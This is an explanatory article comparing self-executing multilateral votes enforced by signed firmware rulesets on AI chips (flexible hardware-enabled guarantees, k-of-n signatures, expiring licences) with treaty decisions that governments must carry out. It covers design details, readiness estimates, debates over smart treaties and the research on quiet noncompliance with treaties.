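# Self-executing votes on AI chips compared with treaty decisions that governments carry out

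## What is a self-executing vote on AI chips?

A self-executing vote on AI chips is a decision by a group of governments that changes which computations the chips will run. It takes effect once enough of those governments have signed a software update with their cryptographic keys, and governments that voted against the change do not need to carry it out. Decisions under ordinary treaties are compliance-dependent, meaning that they legally bind states but little changes until each government acts on them. Self-executing votes on AI chips are so far only a proposal, aimed at states that want common limits on advanced AI but do not trust one another to keep them.

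Suppose five states have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the states vote four to one to lower it to 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

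Under an ordinary treaty, each of the five governments must carry out the vote itself. Its legislature or regulator must write the new cap into domestic rules. An agency must then find out which data centres could exceed the cap, demand their records, send inspectors and penalise any operator that goes over. The four states in the majority may do all this promptly. The fifth, which thinks the lower cap is a mistake, has the same legal duty but can fall short of it in many ways. It can put the bill off to the next session, exempt runs already under way, or give the inspectorate only six staff. It can do any of this without rejecting the vote or leaving the treaty, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is reluctant or just slow.

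If the agreement runs on the chips, the four majority states sign a file containing the new rules. Data-centre operators in all five states load it because chips stop working when their rules expire. From then on, no chip in the fifth state will work in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, even though that state's government has passed no law and sent no inspector. The government can still protest, try to defeat the chips' protections, or start making its own chips, but it can no longer stay in the agreement while doing very little to carry it out.

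### Chips, firmware and keys

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of them, wired together in data centres. The chips appeal to people who design international agreements because they are physical objects made in very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, citing the research group Epoch AI. They point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

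Firmware is the code that runs a device's basic functions, underneath the programs its users install. On many devices, the owner cannot freely replace it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with a feature called Secure Boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed, and that another feature, Rollback Protection, blocks a return to older versions. Whoever holds the signing key, at present a company, therefore already has partial control over what a chip with these features will run.

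A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer shares with everyone. To sign a file, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the rules in the file are sensible, that the signing state's parliament approved them, or that whoever used the key was authorized to.

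The designer turns one company's control into joint control by changing the test that an update must pass. Petrie and Aarne write the new test as a short program. The chip stores a list of *n* authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required, *k*. When an update arrives, the program computes its hash and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips signers who are not on the list or have already been counted, checks the other signatures against the public keys, and approves the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. In the example, *n* is five and *k* is four. A state votes against an update by not signing it, so the program does not record votes against.

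Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change the list of signers or how many of them must sign. Unless the designers set a stricter requirement for such updates, the four states that lowered the cap could use the same four keys to remove the fifth state from the list.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic configuration in which every state or bloc with "approver" status must sign a new set of rules, so one refusal blocks it. A four-to-one vote could lower the cap only under the paper's alternative, the "k of n" rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist that rule and to bargain for enough votes to block an update alone. They give the blocking share as *n* − *k* votes, which is one too few. If four of five votes are enough to pass an update, a state needs two votes to block it. No government is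 outvoted under unanimity, but automatic execution would still bind one that signed and later changed its mind, or whose successor did.

### Rules that chips enforce and rules that chips help to check

The devices in these proposals are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may also permanently disable the AI chip.

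States could build two kinds of agreement on this hardware. A vote can execute itself in the kind that Aarne and Petrie call ruleset-based. In such an agreement, the guarantee processors carry a common set of machine-readable rules and block any computation that breaks them. The rules change only through updates with the required signatures.

In a verification-based agreement, the guarantee processor produces signed records of what the chip has done but does not block anything. It can reduce these records to a single statement, such as that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing how its developers built it. The states decide how to respond to a violation or to a government that declines to supply the records, and would most likely respond by no longer complying themselves. Under such an agreement, the fifth state could continue training models above the new cap after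 the four-to-one vote, but it would have trouble hiding this if the other states knew where all its chips were.

A decision suits the ruleset form only if the guarantee processor can determine, from technical facts available on the device, whether a computation is allowed. A cap on FLOP is among the most suitable rules, but processors must still share running totals so that nobody can evade it by splitting a large run into pieces that each fall under the cap. A ban on malicious use is a poor fit because the same computation can serve good or bad ends. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A vote to forbid "dangerous" research would therefore remain compliance-dependent, whatever hardware the states had installed, until someone found a way to write the prohibition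 as a program.

A ruleset also differs from a remote off-switch because every chip carries the same text. Aarne and Petrie separately discuss mechanisms that would let an authority restrict particular users' chips, such as an operating licence that a government can decline to renew. The distinction between rulesets and off-switches is less firm in practice, because a majority could write a rule against a type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, a danger that Aarne and Petrie also raise.

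### Self-executing votes, self-enforcing agreements and self-executing treaties

Economists and lawyers have long used two similar terms for other things. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps, without outside intervention, because it would not benefit from breaking it. Telser (1980) states in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* that a party stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

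Suppose breaking the training cap is worth 10 to a state today, while keeping it is worth 3 a year starting next year. The state discounts benefits by a fifth for each year it has to wait. The future benefits are then worth 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and so on, for a total of 12. This is more than 10, so the state keeps the agreement. If the cap were worth only 2 a year, the total would be 8 and the state would break it.

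A verification-based agreement has to be self-enforcing in this sense because the chips only supply information. A ruleset-based agreement also has to be self-enforcing, though indirectly, because it carries out votes automatically but does not automatically keep states in the agreement. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state that can manufacture its own chips can leave gradually by making ones without the guarantee processor. It will presumably do so if membership is no longer in its interest.

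In United States law, the term "self-executing treaty" means a treaty that courts apply as federal law without further legislation from Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) depended on whether a treaty obligation was self-executing. In 2004 the International Court of Justice had found that the United States failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. José Medellín, one of the 51, had been sentenced to death in Texas and asked the state's courts to act on that judgment.

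The justices held that the judgment bound the United States under international law but had no direct force in a Texas court, because none of the treaties behind it was self-executing on this point and Congress had passed no law to implement it. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment, but the Court ruled that the memorandum did not bind them either.

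Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The Supreme Court read this as a promise of future action by a country's political branches. If a country doesn't comply, the Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The justices objected that Medellín's reading would remove "the option of noncompliance" that the Charter had left open. On this view, the gap between a binding decision and its execution was part of what the United States agreed to when it joined, and a self-executing vote on AI chips would eliminate that gap.

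A self-executing vote on AI chips would also go further than any self-executing treaty. Such a treaty becomes domestic law without further legislation, but judges still have to apply it and officials still have to obey their rulings. A signed ruleset would take effect on chips without judges or officials, even in a country whose constitution gave it no legal force.

### Where the proposal came from, and where it stands

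Petrie and colleagues credit the original flexHEG concept to David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who worked on it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, argues that law's usual method of punishing people after they break a rule may be useless if the breach causes a large enough catastrophe. States would then need confidence that no rival had the technical means to break the rules alone. The memo proposed chips that destroy themselves if anyone tampers with them, possibly using nanothermite. Their firmware would carry the results of "a multilateral decision-making process" and be renewed through updates signed by several parties. The memo anticipated convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

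In an interim report that followed the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) specified that a quorum, *k* of *n* authorised parties, would sign each update. They also mentioned work on a demonstration unit made of off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, which they did not expect to meet the full security requirements. The idea was still only a list of requirements when Dalrymple (2025) presented it in February 2025 in the talk *flexHEG*, and its feasibility depended on six component problems, not all of them solved.

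The fullest account is the three-part report ARIA commissioned, published in April 2025, which comprises the overview, the technical options and the international applications discussed above. It is less favourable to automatic enforcement than the memo was. Dalrymple originally envisaged chips that would check every rule by themselves and report to nobody, with rules that would limit what later rules could contain. In the report, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Too many rules depend on facts that a chip cannot observe. The scheme would also require trust in near-flawless hardware before anyone had used it widely, and governments might regard a binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

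They concluded that the most likely way to preserve the spirit of the vision was to use the devices for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and to leave out forced updates. The self-executing vote is one of several configurations in the report, and they do not favour it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal from a Washington think tank, also prioritises verification.

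As of December 2026, no system of self-executing votes on AI chips exists, but some of the components do. Manufacturers already sign firmware, and some AI chips can prove to another computer what firmware they are running. The closest proposal to a self-executing vote is a scheme in which several governments must sign before a large training run can start. In a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari places this scheme in the lowest of four readiness categories, "speculative", and records that nobody has built a prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, or what should happen when one of them fails to respond. Ansari rates guarantee processors and built-in off-switches one step higher, as needing research and development. A FLOP cap would need on-chip metering, and Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop it, and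 that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

Legislators are considering much more modest hardware proposals. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how regulators could confirm where chips are to enforce US export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require that kind of location check. This would help the US government enforce its own rules, but would give no other state a say in them. Even the feasibility of these checks is disputed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia staff saying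 privately that of course they could do it.

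## How would a vote take effect on the chips?

A signed ruleset changes nothing until someone loads it onto a chip, and the chip's owner may prefer the old rules. In an appendix to their report, Aarne and Petrie give every ruleset an expiry date, so an owner can ignore a vote only until the rules already on the chip expire.

### From the factory to lockdown

The manufacturer first stores the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. The device can then check the approvers' signatures without contacting them.

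After the approvers settle on new rules, programmers turn the text into firmware, and each government that agrees signs the same file. The file specifies its own update lifetime, and Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example. They would make the first lifetimes shorter, perhaps one month, so engineers could replace faulty code quickly. Later lifetimes could be longer, unless AI was changing so fast that the rules needed constant revision.

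Larger changes can require more signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a preset range. Lowering a training cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP changes a single number, so it might need fewer signatures than adding a new kind of rule.

Operators can collect the signed file by any route, including a memory stick, so data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security can still receive it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) also allows delivery on physical media in its scheme, which would use expiring licences to pause chips already in service. Petrie and Aarne mention data diodes, one-way links that let updates in without letting secrets out.

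Once the file passes the signature check, the guarantee processor switches to the new rules, and rollback protection stops the operator from restoring the old ones.

A clock on the device measures how much of the lifetime is left. An owner could postpone the expiry date by slowing the clock, so the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, called for tamper detection to cover the clock too. Designers could count the chip's working cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner might then leave the chip idle and save up permitted use.

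If a ruleset expires before the operator has loaded a newer one, the chip locks down or, in some versions, permits only a minimal set of computations. It should work normally again once the operator loads a ruleset that has not expired.

Petrie and Aarne reach the same result in a slightly different way. In their version, the chip needs a new licence every so often, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules the chip may run. A chip with older rules stops even if its owner has obtained a new licence.

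*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes a similar arrangement as a slow loop, in which people decide and sign, and a fast loop, in which hardware applies the result immediately. A thief with four of the five states' keys would control the slow loop and could change the training cap.

### Why rulesets expire, and who can extend them

States could let operators choose when to install updates if the chips only had to report on themselves, because each report would show which rules the chip was running. This would not work if the chips had to enforce the rules, because an operator who disliked a new cap would not install it.

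Aarne and Petrie consider a milder remedy, in which owners prove which version they are running and other states threaten to retaliate against those who do not update. This causes problems whether or not chips can return to older versions. If they can, an operator could install the new rules, prove it, and secretly return to the old ones. If they cannot, a state could wait until everyone else has updated and then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

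Expiry limits that advantage but doesn't remove it. A chip with three months left on its ruleset can keep running under it for those three months, even after a new ruleset is issued. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this delay, but they would also create more work for operators and leave negotiators less time.

Negotiators need time because every chip in the system locks down if the current ruleset expires before the approvers agree on the next one. Any approver could exploit this by threatening to withhold its signature. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the current ruleset. A lower threshold is easier to justify for an extension than for a new ruleset, since an extension only prolongs restrictions that the approvers have already adopted.

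The threshold for an extension can also be too low. Aarne and Petrie mention that in the simplest case one approver's signature could be enough. This might be tolerable where every approver must sign a new ruleset, but it would undermine a system in which four of five states can outvote the fifth. The fifth state would keep its own chips under the old cap by signing an extension every three months.

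Suppose *n* states hold keys, a new ruleset needs *k* signatures, and an extension of the old one needs *m*. Once a vote has passed, at most *n* − *k* states have not signed the new ruleset. If *m* is no larger than *n* − *k*, those states could keep the old rules in force by themselves. With five states and a signing threshold of four, at most one state has not signed, so an extension must require at least two signatures to prevent this. If it requires three, the outvoted state has to persuade two of the governments that have just signed the lower cap.

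Those two might help in secret. Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that publicly signs a stricter ruleset and privately signs an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, because more governments have to collude.

Other states could also require proof from chips of which version they are running, although a government might claim that the chips went missing in transit. A third remedy would be to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every file it signed and block conflicting signatures. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this mechanism to further research.

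### A timeline for an outvoted state

The timeline below shows a vote by the five states to lower the training cap. A new ruleset needs four signatures, an extension needs three, and each ruleset expires at the end of a quarter.

| Date | What happens | Where this leaves the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Version 7 takes effect, with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It expires at the end of 31 March. | Its data centres run version 7, as everyone's do. |
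| 15 February | Four states sign version 8, with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. It expires at the end of 30 June. | It votes against version 8 by not signing. Its chips still run version 7. |
| Late February | Operators in the four majority states load version 8 and cannot go back. | Its operators wait. They can still train above the new cap. |
| Mid-March | The fifth state proposes an extension of version 7. | It has one signature and needs three. |
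| 31 March | Version 7 expires at midnight. | Any chip still running version 7 locks down. |
| 1 April | Version 8 is the only ruleset in date. | Operators load it and accept the lower cap, or leave their chips idle. |
| 30 June | The four majority states replace version 8, or any three of them extend it. | Nobody needs its signature. |

The fifth government never acts on the decision, but the companies that own the chips have a strong commercial reason to load version 8 before lockdown. After the vote, restoring the higher cap takes four signatures, so the fifth government would have to persuade three of the four that outvoted it.

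A state that waits could use the 44 days between 15 February and 31 March for a larger run than version 8 allows. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 66,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, ten times the version 8 cap. The majority could remove this advantage by writing a start date of 1 April into version 8, so that the cap fell everywhere at once, but this would give their own developers the same 44 days.

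A developer in the fifth state might also be halfway through a large run when the old rules expire. Petrie and Aarne sketch how the chips would count the run's operations. Each guarantee processor logs how many operations each chip has contributed to the data it holds, and sends the log whenever it passes data to another chip. The receiving processor keeps the highest figure for each source instead of adding totals together. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running counter would give 5,000 because it would count the first 2,000 twice. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

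If the run has already passed 10²⁵ FLOP when version 8 arrives, it cannot continue. Saving the half-trained model and continuing in a new run, with the FLOP count back at zero, would not help much. In Petrie and Aarne's design, large amounts of outside data can enter a cluster only after an auditor has vouched for the data's origin or a long delay has passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, they estimate that a developer training a model over successive runs would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

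### What governments would still have to do

The vote takes effect only on chips with a working guarantee processor, and governments would have to make sure that factories produce these processors honestly. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc stay on site, that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and that experts examine a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slips *n* doctored devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance that the sample includes at least one doctored device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a sample of one in a thousand, this chance is 63% for 1,000 doctored devices and just under 10% for 100. The examiners would still have to recognise the fault.

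Governments would also have to get the new chips into data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading AI chips. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the new generation made the old one useless for frontier work. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start in earnest.

In the meantime, the older chips keep running regardless of any vote. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will stay outside any hardware regime during the transition. States would have to declare these chips, register them and let others check the register.

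Some chips would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is so large. A site with 1,000 H100s can look like a hotel or a supermarket from above, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

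A ruleset helps with new chips that go missing. A smuggler can keep a stolen chip running by loading each update, but the chip will still apply the cap unless the smuggler also breaks its protections.

Inspectors would have to look for such tampering, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that states could rely on the protections without some supervision. According to Ansari, companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for software flaws, which chipmakers can largely prevent with existing techniques. A national laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but repeating such delicate work on thousands of chips would be impractical. A state could do far more damage by corrupting the design or the factory, because every chip in a production run would then have the weakness.

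Ansari therefore recommends the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. Seals don't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking them leaves traces that an inspector can find. Under this standard, the automatic part of the system depends on governments letting inspectors in.

People would also have to judge whatever the chips cannot measure. *Resourced Authority* has an adjudicator outside the hardware decide whether a computation did harm. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the rules ban certain training runs outright, while developers of other powerful models share safety test results for governments to judge.

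Even a simple FLOP cap needs people to notice when it is becoming less effective and call another vote. Ansari describes how developers can train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays under the limit. More efficient training methods also weaken the cap, because they allow developers to train more capable models within it each year.

An outvoted government could still delay these supporting duties by registering old chips slowly or giving inspectors few staff. But delay would no longer preserve the higher cap on chips that carry the ruleset, which would in time include most chips suited to frontier training. To keep training above the new cap at scale, the government would have to order operators to refuse the update, leaving data centres idle, or start producing unrestricted chips. Other states would probably notice either move, and Aarne and Petrie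 expect them to have time to react because building up a new supply of chips is slow.

The alternative is a covert programme, which would hide older chips or try to defeat the protections on new ones. This takes money, specialists and secrecy, and a government that was caught could hardly blame legislative delays. A government that wanted to resist would therefore have to defy the vote openly or conceal its evasion, instead of simply failing to act, which is easy to do and to excuse.

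### How ready the parts are

The steps that resemble ordinary chip security are the most developed. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips could support expiring licences within a year if they could verify firmware, block rollbacks and store data in secure permanent memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had all of these features. Ansari adds that the H100 has counters that track its operations, though engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Enabling functions by licence is already a commercial practice, as Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

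Someone who has the chip in hand can attack a firmware licence relatively easily. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each future chip. Each block would disable some essential function unless it found a current authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. At just under 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Engineers can concentrate their defences around the guarantee processor, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

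Nobody has yet shown that all this works across a training cluster. Ansari notes that the H100's mode for protected computing does not cover workloads spread over many chips, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and an open design for the guarantee processor 10 to 40, within an overall research effort costing $10 million to $100 million. They wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres due to be built before 2030. That date now looks very hard to meet, because guarantee processors are still at the research stage in 2026.

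According to both 2026 surveys, on-site inspectors are the most dependable tool at present. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include firmware licences. They also think states could already control any chips they know about by gathering them into monitored facilities and, as a last resort, cutting the power. This approach is cruder than a signed update and needs the host government's cooperation every day.

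A pending American bill would also allow the use of inspectors. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a "chip security mechanism" could be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department could therefore apply the law without requiring any new function on the chip. In November 2026, senators were considering this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America.

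### The argument over smart treaties

Political scientists have debated whether software on blockchains could carry out agreements between states. A blockchain is a transaction record that many computers share so that no single party can alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves digital money when its conditions are met.

Reinsberg (2020), in *Fully-automated liberalism*, argues that smart contracts could let states make credible promises because the contracts are guaranteed to execute. Each state would deposit money in a contract and lose it if it broke its promise. A government could also bind its successors. Reinsberg suggests that if President Obama had staked money on the Paris climate agreement, President Trump's withdrawal would have sent the deposit to a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change.

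Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, replies that very little of this would be automatic. He imagines two hostile nations that sign a non-aggression pact under which an attacker's deposit goes to the victim. One claims that the other has attacked, and the other denies it. The contract can process only information on the blockchain, so a third party whom both nations trust has to report what happened, and the transfer then depends on that party's judgement.

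Reinsberg had anticipated the problem and proposed using betting markets to establish whether an event had occurred, or connected sensors to report it. Lehmann answers that a market still needs someone to declare which bets have won, and that a market which settles on its own price can be manipulated. Whoever runs the sensors becomes the trusted third party.

This objection does not apply to chips when the rule concerns something that happens on the chip itself, such as the size of a training run. A sound device prevents the violation, so nobody has to report it or prove it to a judge. This is an advantage over the non-aggression pact, but it does not extend to facts outside the device, such as where a batch of data came from or whether a warehouse holds unregistered chips. Lehmann's point about sensors also applies to the guarantee processor. States that no longer need a trusted referee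 still need to trust the people who designed, made and tested the processor.

Lehmann's other main objection is that a smart contract, like a ticket machine, can give back only what someone has put into it. No program can take money from a national treasury, so a smart treaty amounts to an escrow account, in which a neutral party holds money and pays it out according to the terms of a deal. States have used such accounts without blockchains. Iran deposited the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money under the Algiers Accords of 1981, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 to have sanctions lifted.

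Lehmann quotes with approval Reinsberg's concession that a blockchain is as ineffective as ordinary international law when decisions have to be carried out in the physical world. He also warns that a lost or stolen private key permanently compromises an account. A ruleset update could replace a lost key, but only if the remaining signers can reach the threshold. If every approver has to sign, one lost key could block all future changes.

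Reinsberg also saw rigidity as a weakness of smart contracts. A contract runs automatically only if its drafters have foreseen every contingency, and states often want room to adapt. Rulesets avoid much of this problem because the approvers can revise them every few months. But this means that a state joining the agreement accepts rules nobody has written yet, unless the design limits what later rulesets may contain.

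The objection about deposits still applies in part to chips. A state's stock of compliant chips serves as its deposit, and a vote can restrict or disable those chips but nothing else the state owns. Chips have an advantage over escrow because the state can keep using them, whereas money in escrow is frozen. Their disadvantage is that they sit in the state's own data centres, within reach of its engineers, while Lehmann sees the main attraction of a smart treaty as putting money beyond any nation's jurisdiction.

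If a state stopped buying compliant chips, a vote would also soon have little of value left to disable. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, chips lose their value for frontier work within about four years of a new generation's launch.

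## What does quiet noncompliance do for states?

Self-executing votes would leave outvoted governments much less room for quiet noncompliance, which means delaying, diluting or ignoring a decision without openly rejecting it or leaving the agreement. Supporters see this as a large part of the idea's appeal. It may also be a drawback, because quiet noncompliance, though a way to cheat, helps governments tolerate votes they have lost and stay in agreements they have come to dislike.

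### How governments fall short

Delay is the easiest form of quiet noncompliance to excuse, since most treaties that regulate an economy take years to put into effect. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that a snapshot of compliance can therefore mislead. The START treaty, for example, gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals. In the early years of such a treaty, a government that intends to do nothing looks much like one that is preparing to comply.

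A government can also keep only to the letter of its duty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese firms limited their own sales. The United States imposed no quota, but the firms could guess that it would restrict their imports if they refused.

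A state can police weakly when a treaty binds states but regulates the conduct of companies or individuals. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes this problem in eleven international fisheries commissions. Member states saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries' fleets would probably ignore.

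Finally, a government can say that it is unable to comply, and often this is true. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. According to Chayes and Chayes, a group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Because the excuse is so often true, governments that could comply but would rather not can plausibly use it too.

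### What governments gain from it

Quiet noncompliance spares a government a public defeat at home. A prime minister who has promised to resist a measure and then loses the vote can accept the obligation abroad while doing very little at home to carry it out. The opposition then has no new law to attack, and other states have no formal rejection to respond to. The delay may also leave the problem to the next government.

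Quiet noncompliance also gives a government some flexibility when circumstances change. Downs and colleagues use this to explain lenient trade penalties. Leaders know that a recession or a foreign competitor's breakthrough may one day make it politically very damaging to refuse to protect an industry, but they do not know when. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they badly need to.

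States that agree on a training cap might want similar leeway to exceed it. Suppose a government discovers that attackers can take control of an AI model its hospitals use, and that the quickest fix needs a training run above the cap. Under an ordinary treaty, the government could allow the run and explain itself afterwards. A guarantee processor would block the run until enough states had signed an exception.

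Noncompliance can also show how strongly a state objects. Voting against a measure has few consequences, so a "no" vote may express anything from mild doubt to fierce opposition. A government that ignores the decision for two years, despite criticism and the threat of legal action, gives a clearer sign of strong opposition, and the majority may decide to soften the rule. A government that blames its understaffed ministries, however, hides an objection it may want others to notice. Under a self-executing vote, other states would see only a missing signature until the government did something more drastic.

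The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how tolerating breaches can keep states inside an agreement. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, and required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

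According to Chayes and Chayes, the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal in response. The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, which conflicted with the treaty. It tried to reinterpret the text because abandoning the treaty would have done it more political damage. Both governments stretched the agreement without leaving it, and neither built a nationwide missile defence.

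### Are most breaches deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes believe that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. They call these "defenses" in the legal sense, because other parties often accept them as excuses.

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect states to comply with treaties in general. Officials do not have time to reconsider every commitment, so they tend to follow the existing rule. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove with statistics that states generally comply. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

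"On Compliance", by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concludes that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. It gives the example of American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seem content. The acceptable level is higher when other states rely heavily on the rule, as they do with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

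Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but they think it proves little. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, states may comply with their treaties because they sign only those that require little of them.

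One proposed measure of a treaty is its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. By this measure, some celebrated treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

In one model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and consider lowering them together. The deeper the cut, the more each country would gain by secretly or openly going back on it, and this gain grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent is stable if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why deeper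 agreements may need stronger enforcement.

The available evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side. Downs and colleagues concede that strongly enforced agreements are rare, which makes it hard to test whether enforcement leads to deeper agreements. They also acknowledge that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with few enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the collapse of Soviet power explains this.

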